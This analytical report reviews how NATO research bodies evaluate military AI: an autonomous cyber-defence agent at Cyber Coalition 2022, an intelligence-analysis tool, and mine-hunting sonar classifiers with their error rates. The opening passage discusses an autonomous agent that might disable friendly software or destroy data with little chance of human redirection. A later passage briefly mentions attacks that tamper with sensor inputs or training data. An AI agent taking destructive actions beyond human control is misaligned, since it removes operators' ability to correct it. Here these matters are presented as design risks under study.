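The agent has plenty of time in this example because the vehicle is parked and mechanics are nearby. During a mission, it might have to choose between deleting a suspicious program and leaving the vehicle's communications at risk. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent could disable friendly software or destroy important data, and they weigh this against the deaths an enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. Rules of engagement would limit the agent's destructive actions, which it could take only on its own computer. A remote controller should be able to observe and redirect the agent, but the authors expect this will often be impossible.

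People would therefore control the agent mainly through rules they set in advance, much like the commander who sends a robot into a tunnel. This is harder because the agent is designed to keep learning, so its behaviour may drift from what testers saw. It also has to hide from enemy malware, and reports to its own side could reveal it.

### Six teams at Cyber Coalition 2022

An international working group built a first prototype of the agent in 2021. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a self-contained demonstration that the agent could respond to an indicated attack with a defensive action. A prototype from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was then part of Cyber Coalition, NATO's annual cyber-defence exercise in Estonia, in November 2022.

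*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which six teams, working remotely from several countries, had to set up the computer systems and power grid of an imaginary military base and keep them running. A power cut of more than ten minutes could take critical systems offline. The teams did not know the scenario or networks beforehand, and they attacked one another while defending their own systems. The experimenters gave the agent to three teams, chosen at random. They assessed its contribution using the teams' own reports and the total time their systems stayed up.

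All six teams kept their grids online, according to Argonne National Laboratory, so the grid task was too easy to distinguish the teams that had the agent from those that did not. Total uptime could still have differed because it covered more than the grid, but six teams is a very small sample. Even if the three teams with the agent had all beaten the other three, a useless agent would produce that result by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six.

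The teams also attack one another, which can distort the comparison. If the agent saved its users an hour of defensive work and they spent that hour attacking a team without it, that team's uptime would fall and the agent would look more protective than it was. An outside team that attacked everyone in the same way would make the comparison fairer, but the exercise would lose the contest that makes it attractive.

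The prototype also had a smaller role than the one IST-152 imagined. Argonne describes it as software that collected data, mapped how attacks related to the network, and advised users on what to do next. Blakely, who led the experiment and works at Argonne, valued seeing the network as the agent represented it. The test also showed where the prototype's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed work. These findings are useful to developers but do not show whether a crew could leave its vehicle's defence to such an agent.

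### A randomized test with intelligence analysts

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers are from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich and the German company Aleph Alpha, and they do not present it as the work of an STO group. Participants rated probability and confidence on scales from NATO doctrine.

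Thirty students on a master's programme in intelligence and security studies had 30 minutes to brief a military leader on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. The researchers assigned them at random to work with or without an AI tool called deepCOM. Everyone had the same 50 news articles, all of which contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". About a third were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third were unrelated to it.

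The AI group could ask questions in ordinary language, read automatic summaries, and see names, places and dates highlighted. The control group used the same interface with a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. For 25 minutes, participants answered factual questions and cited a source for each answer, which made it harder to succeed by guessing or relying on memory. In the last five minutes, they rated how likely various statements were to be true and how confident they felt.

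The AI group produced better assessments under this time pressure, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. It was no more confident in its sources than the other group. Both groups had the same articles, so the AI users had no reason to trust the evidence more.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of a benefit than anything from the exercises. The control group also had a working search tool, and a comparison with no tool would have overstated the AI's benefit. The result is still narrow because the participants were students, the task lasted half an hour, the experts' estimates were only a proxy for the truth about a disputed event, and no enemy was trying to mislead the software. Nitzl and colleagues also see limits to using AI on ambiguous and contradictory information, which is common in war.

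### Explanations and wrong answers

STO researchers have long recommended explainable AI. Granak, Reding and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence Review*, 2022) summarized the organization's work from 2010 to 2021 and concluded that users also need training, critical judgement and an understanding of AI's limits. IST-144, one of the groups they cover, developed tools for searching text, images and video. It warned of high false alarm rates in large military datasets and argued that decision-makers must be able to document why a system recommended an action. But the group expected this documentation to become too complex for people as systems grew. An operator with ten seconds needs one or two reasons that are easy to check, though a full record may help investigators after an accident.

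Even a short explanation can do harm if it makes wrong answers more convincing. The figures below are invented to show what could happen when designers add explanations. In this example, an operator receives 100 recommendations, 80 of which are correct. A decision is right if the operator accepts a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
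| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 78 |

With the explanations, the operator makes more correct decisions and would probably report more trust, but catches only two of the machine's 20 errors instead of ten. If those errors are buses that the software has labelled as missile launchers, the explanations have made the system more dangerous.

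To find out whether people spot a tool's mistakes, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong and count how often people accept them. The published summaries of the ANTICIPE, cyber agent and chatbot tests do not report this count. Uptime and victory in a wargame reflect the combined effect of the machine's good and bad advice. The better assessments in the German experiment have the same limitation, since results could improve overall even if some analysts became worse at spotting the tool's mistakes.

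Exercises are a good place to collect this evidence. Their organizers write the script, so they know where the simulated enemy is and can plant a false report. They could then record whether staff pass the report on, check it or reject it, and whether an explanation changes their response.

### Maven

NATO already uses AI tools of this kind. In 2025 it bought the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines data from many sources for commanders and their staff. The Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, uses it to prepare NATO's exercises. The centre's staff believe the tools they are building on Maven will make them more efficient, and say they can show users a working example within days and refine it with their feedback.

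This kind of feedback works well for finding problems such as a slow map or a confusing menu. It is much less likely to reveal a plausible error, because users can't report errors they haven't noticed. The speed of development also makes a single large trial less useful. Short tests with planted errors, repeated after each major change, would suit Maven better. The Joint Warfare Centre is well placed to run them because it already prepares the exercises.

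## What trials of vehicles, sensors and software show about reliability

The exercises with headquarters staff and cyber teams did not establish how often the software was wrong. Errors are easier to measure at sea, where researchers can lay dummy mines on the seabed and count how many a vehicle finds. The STO's laboratory, CMRE, has studied mine hunting for years, and its papers contain some of the organization's most detailed public figures on the reliability of an AI system.

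### From submarines to mines

According to CMRE, it grew out of an anti-submarine centre that started with nine NATO countries as partners and money from the United States. The centre advised the alliance's Atlantic commander and studied how sound travels under water, first from a converted freighter and from 1988 aboard the *Alliance*, a research ship designed to be very quiet. In the 1990s the centre applied high-frequency acoustics to mines. After 2003 it helped develop the sonar and underwater autonomy that its mine-hunting vehicles now use.

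Mines are cheap and do great damage. In 1991, a mine costing a few tens of thousands of dollars disabled USS *Princeton*, a two-billion-dollar warship, according to CMRE's *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare* (2026). Removing mines is slow and dangerous, so navies want robots to search for them while the crew stays outside the minefield. These robots raise fewer moral problems than an armed robot in a tunnel because they don't attack anyone, but a ship may later sail over a mine they missed.

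### How the vehicle searches

CMRE's main search vehicle, MUSCLE, travels underwater at about 3.5 knots and scans the seabed on either side. A sonar sends out a pulse of sound and calculates an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return. A longer row of receivers gives a sharper picture, but a small vehicle can't carry a long one. MUSCLE therefore uses a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines the echoes from many pulses along its track as if one much longer row had received them. Its pictures reach about 140 metres, with pixels 1.5 centimetres across.

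This only works with a very precise record of where the vehicle was at each pulse. At the sonar's frequency of 300 kilohertz, a sound wave in water is about five millimetres long, and the software has to align the echoes to within a fraction of that. A current that pushes the vehicle off course will blur the picture.

An object on the seabed reflects sound and blocks it from the ground behind, so it appears in a sonar image as a bright spot with a dark shadow. *Through-the-sensor performance estimation of the Mondrian detection algorithm in sonar imagery* describes how CMRE's detector finds these pairs by comparing the average brightness of small patches with thresholds. Rocks and debris also cast shadows, so the detector raises many false alarms.

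The software then cuts out a square four or five metres wide around each alarm and passes it to a convolutional neural network. The network slides small filters over the image that each respond to a local pattern, such as the edge of a shadow. Later layers combine the responses into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the object is to be a mine. The network learns the filters from thousands of examples of targets and clutter, the term for harmless objects.

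*Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance* (Dugelay, Williams and colleagues, 2019) explains that CMRE trains small networks on its own sonar images instead of adapting large ones trained on photographs. *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (2021) reports that networks with between a thousandth and a millionth of the usual number of parameters matched or surpassed a human expert at classification. The comparison covers only classification, so it doesn't count mines that the detector missed.

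The vehicle may pass the same object several times, so another program merges repeated detections. In an illustration by Dugelay and colleagues, the program reduces 13 detections to six objects, four of them real targets and two false alarms. It also estimates how uncertain each object's position is, which matters because a second vehicle, BIONDo, has to find the object again and inspect it with an acoustic camera that reaches at most 15 metres.

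### Residual risk and replanning

CMRE produces a residual risk map because a list of contacts doesn't show a captain where the vehicle might have missed a mine. The map divides the search area into cells and gives the probability that a mine in each cell would have gone undetected. The estimate depends on distance from the sonar, the quality of the echoes and the texture of the seabed. Sand ripples raise the risk because their shadows can hide a mine.

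The map also accounts for uncertainty by adding it to each cell's expected risk. For example, a cell with an expected risk of 10% and an uncertainty of 15 points counts as 25%, so it ranks as worse than a cell with an expected risk of 20% and an uncertainty of two points. This favours caution, since places with uncertain estimates get a second look as well as places known to be bad.

Dugelay and colleagues also simulate a mission, using data from a 2018 exercise, to show how a vehicle could use the map to replan its route. The vehicle starts with straight tracks that fit the shape of the area and updates the map after each one. When it finds a field of ripples, it turns to follow the ridges, which reduces the shadows and improves the chance of detecting a mine.

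This map comes closest of all the STO's tools to what trust calibration needs, because it shows the crew where to rely on the machine and where not to. Its percentages still need checking, which researchers could do by laying dummy mines in many cells with a stated risk of 20% and seeing whether the vehicle misses about one in five.

### A test off Portugal

In September 2022 CMRE took MUSCLE and BIONDo to two exercises in the Atlantic. Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues (2023) report in *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* that a new program, which detects and classifies in one step, gave 56% of the targets a score above 0.5. The older detector found 28%. The new program runs eight networks over the whole sonar image, which was too much for the vehicle's processor. The researchers ran it on the data offline, so MUSCLE could not use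 it at sea.

Another network did run on board in real time, although outside the main detection chain. It classified each object and estimated the quality of the image. The researchers used this estimate to remove contacts from poor images, which reduced false alarms by about 20% but also slightly lowered the probability of correct classification. The network also labelled each object's shape, and was correct for 64% of the Manta mines it received and 48% of the Rockan mines.

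The new program doubled the detection rate but still left 44% of the targets below the threshold. If a second pass had the same chance of success and its misses were independent of those on the first, the two together would find 81%. In practice they would find fewer, because a half-buried mine is hard to detect on both passes.

Pailhas and colleagues don't give the number of targets or false alarms, so readers can't tell whether the new program found more mines but also raised more false alarms, or how much work the 20% reduction saved. The quality filter could also mislead the crew, who may take an empty list to mean that nothing is on the seabed. If the software drops a contact because the picture was bad, the crew should send the vehicle back to that spot.

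### How false alarms become work

If a vehicle produces five false alarms per square kilometre, a navy searching 40 square kilometres must check 200 harmless contacts. Checking them on a screen at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours. If a second vehicle has to visit each contact and needs half an hour per visit, the checks take 100 hours, and cutting false alarms by 20% would save 20 hours.

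False-alarm rates at sea vary widely from place to place. *Exploiting phase information in synthetic aperture sonar images for target classification* (Williams, 2018) lists the alarms that CMRE's detector raised on clutter in five sea trials, before a network had sorted them. *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gerg and Williams, 2018) reports tests of a small network on images from the same trials. It measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a random target a higher score than a random piece of clutter. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

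| Trial | Area (km²) | Alarms on clutter | Alarms per km² | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonassola, Italy, 2014 | 38.9 | 77,222 | 1,985 | 0.981 |
| Ostend, Belgium, 2015 | 22.6 | 46,832 | 2,072 | 0.946 |
| Cartagena, Spain, 2015 | 55.5 | 43,847 | 790 | 0.995 |
| Hyères, France, 2016 | 43.8 | 23,366 | 533 | 0.992 |
| Patras, Greece, 2017 | 19.4 | 4,058 | 209 | 0.988 |

If a network wrongly kept 1% of the clutter at every site, a search of 40 square kilometres would leave about 84 false alarms off Patras, Greece, and about 830 off Ostend, Belgium. At half an hour each, checking them would take 42 hours off Patras and more than 17 days off Ostend. Off Bonassola, the same error rate would produce 772 false alarms alongside at most 375 real targets, so most of the contacts left to check would be false.

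Ostend had the most clutter and the lowest AUC, so a crew there would have had the most contacts to check and the least help sorting them. Williams explains that strong North Sea currents kept the vehicle from holding a straight line, which blurred the images. Williams had already found in *Fast target detection in synthetic aperture sonar imagery* (2015), a study of about 160 square kilometres, that image quality and seabed conditions affected detection most. According to Marine Technology News, MUSCLE can now measure currents and adjust its search pattern to them.

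Better networks may help too. When Gerg and Williams used a larger network first trained on photographs, the AUC off Ostend rose from 0.946 to 0.981. This counts against CMRE's preference for small networks, at least in difficult waters. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery Using Large Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also uses large networks.

### REP(MUS) and Dynamic Messenger

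The 2022 test was part of a series. The Portuguese Navy leads REP(MUS), an annual exercise in which navies, companies and universities test uncrewed maritime systems. Dynamic Messenger, under NATO's Maritime Command, follows it and focuses on bringing such systems into naval operations.

CMRE supplies the network that connects the participants. In 2023 it linked more than 100 vehicles, sensors and other nodes from 14 countries, according to NATO STO. CMRE's *Technical Demonstration and Interoperability* (2026) reports more than 200 in September 2025, exchanging several thousand messages a minute. CMRE also flew a drone that recognizes floating mines. At a separate event in Istanbul the following month, a drone detected and tracked drifting mines and reported their positions without human help.

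The vehicles exchange tasks through a draft standard developed by an STO task group, SCI-343, so one country's vehicle can report a suspicious object and another's can take on the inspection. In 2022 this worked without long preparation, which is evidence that allied systems can cooperate. But a common message format doesn't make the contents of the messages comparable. A score of 0.8 from one navy's classifier may mean something different from 0.8 from another's, so the crew receiving the score needs to know how often each classifier has been right.

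A demonstration at sea shows that a system can work outside the laboratory, with waves, poor communications and other people's equipment, but not how often it works. A drone that misses one mine in four on average would still find all ten dummy mines in an exercise about one time in 18. Exercises also tend to take place in waters the organizers know, with engineers nearby and no enemy trying to hide the mines.

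### Supervision under water and ship tracking

Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so submerged vehicles communicate by sound. JANUS, a NATO standard for digital underwater communication, gives equipment from different makers a common signal, but its basic rate is only about 80 bits per second. At that rate, one of the small sonar images that Williams used, which has 267 by 267 pixels, would take about two hours to send uncompressed at eight bits per pixel. A supervisor on a ship can therefore receive a position and a score while the vehicle is submerged, and can perhaps order it to stop, but can't easily look at the image and judge for themselves.

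CMRE's Mainsail tool combines ship-tracking data with other sources to alert operators to ships behaving unusually near undersea cables and pipelines. CMRE researchers also re-examined tracking and satellite data around the Nord Stream explosions and the cutting of a cable to the Shetland Islands, both in 2022. Studying known incidents can show whether the data contained a warning, but not how many innocent ships would have triggered the same alert. A gap in a ship's signal may mean that the crew switched off the transmitter or that reception was poor, so an alert should show how complete the data are as well as how unusual the ship's course looks.

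### Radar images and recorded data

In SET-283, the STO's sensors panel worked on the same recognition problem in radar images. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from a moving aircraft or satellite, much as MUSCLE does under water. A tank's radar image changes with the viewing angle and the equipment on its hull, so a classifier needs examples of many variations. If all the training images of one type of tank come from the same field, the network may learn to recognize the field rather than the tank. Cognitive radar, which adapts its transmissions to the echoes it receives, is even harder to test because each measurement depends on earlier ones.

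Two meetings of the information systems panel, IST-160 and IST-190, dealt with algorithms that researchers had tested on recorded data. This is a good way to compare programs, since each can process the same images, but it is less informative about a system that acts on its results. When MUSCLE turns to follow sand ripples, it changes which images it will collect next, and a recording can't show what those would have been.

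### Why learning systems are hard to verify

Engineers use neural networks to recognize mines because nobody can write down what every mine looks like on every kind of seabed. The specification is therefore an error rate under stated conditions, which testers have to estimate from a sample. With ordinary software, engineers can write down what the program should do and check each requirement.

To be 95% confident that a vehicle finds at least 95% of mines, testers need 59 finds in a row. They need another 59 for each kind of seabed they want to cover, and may have to start again whenever engineers retrain the network. Certifying the crew and the machine together, as Missy Cummings proposed in Berlin, would require more runs with different crews.

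The test data must also be separate from the training data. Gerg and Williams rightly trained on trials from 2008 to 2013 and tested on trials from 2014 to 2017. But they also used the test images to decide when to stop training, so their AUCs are probably somewhat too high.

More surprisingly, Gerg and Williams found that one of their networks had internally grouped images by sea trial, although it had not been given that information. They suggest that the grouping reflected differences in sediment, seabed texture or sonar data processing. The last possibility is the most worrying, because a routine change to the processing software could then affect how well the network recognizes mines. Testing only the overall score would not reveal this dependence.

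More varied data would help expose such problems. In October 2025, CMRE ran a sea trial, SEPIEX25, to collect data for recognizing mines with new kinds of sonar. Twenty-three outside participants from seven NATO countries took part. CMRE is also developing a standard format for exchanging sonar data, which could ease the STO's data-sharing problem if navies use it.

Even a large and varied test measures only average performance, and an enemy can look for cases where the system fails. Attackers may alter what a sensor receives so that the model misclassifies it, or tamper with the model's training data. In mine warfare, they could also scatter cheap decoys. In the earlier example, 200 more alarms caused by decoys would add another 100 hours of inspection, even if the network were no worse at recognizing real mines. Testers therefore need people who try to defeat the system, and should report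 those results separately from its performance in ordinary conditions.

### Language models

The STO has addressed language models through IST-HFM-225, a meeting on generative AI, and SAS-SCI-207, a group building an assessment framework. Such a framework yields error rates only when someone applies it to a particular model and task.

Such a test is harder to design than a mine-hunting trial because a good summary of an intelligence report can take many forms. But parts of the task have right answers. Testers can put ten important facts into a set of reports, then count how many the model leaves out and how many others it invents. They should also repeat each question many times, because the answers vary. A model that omits an enemy minefield from one summary in 20 has about a 60% chance of including it in all of ten runs.
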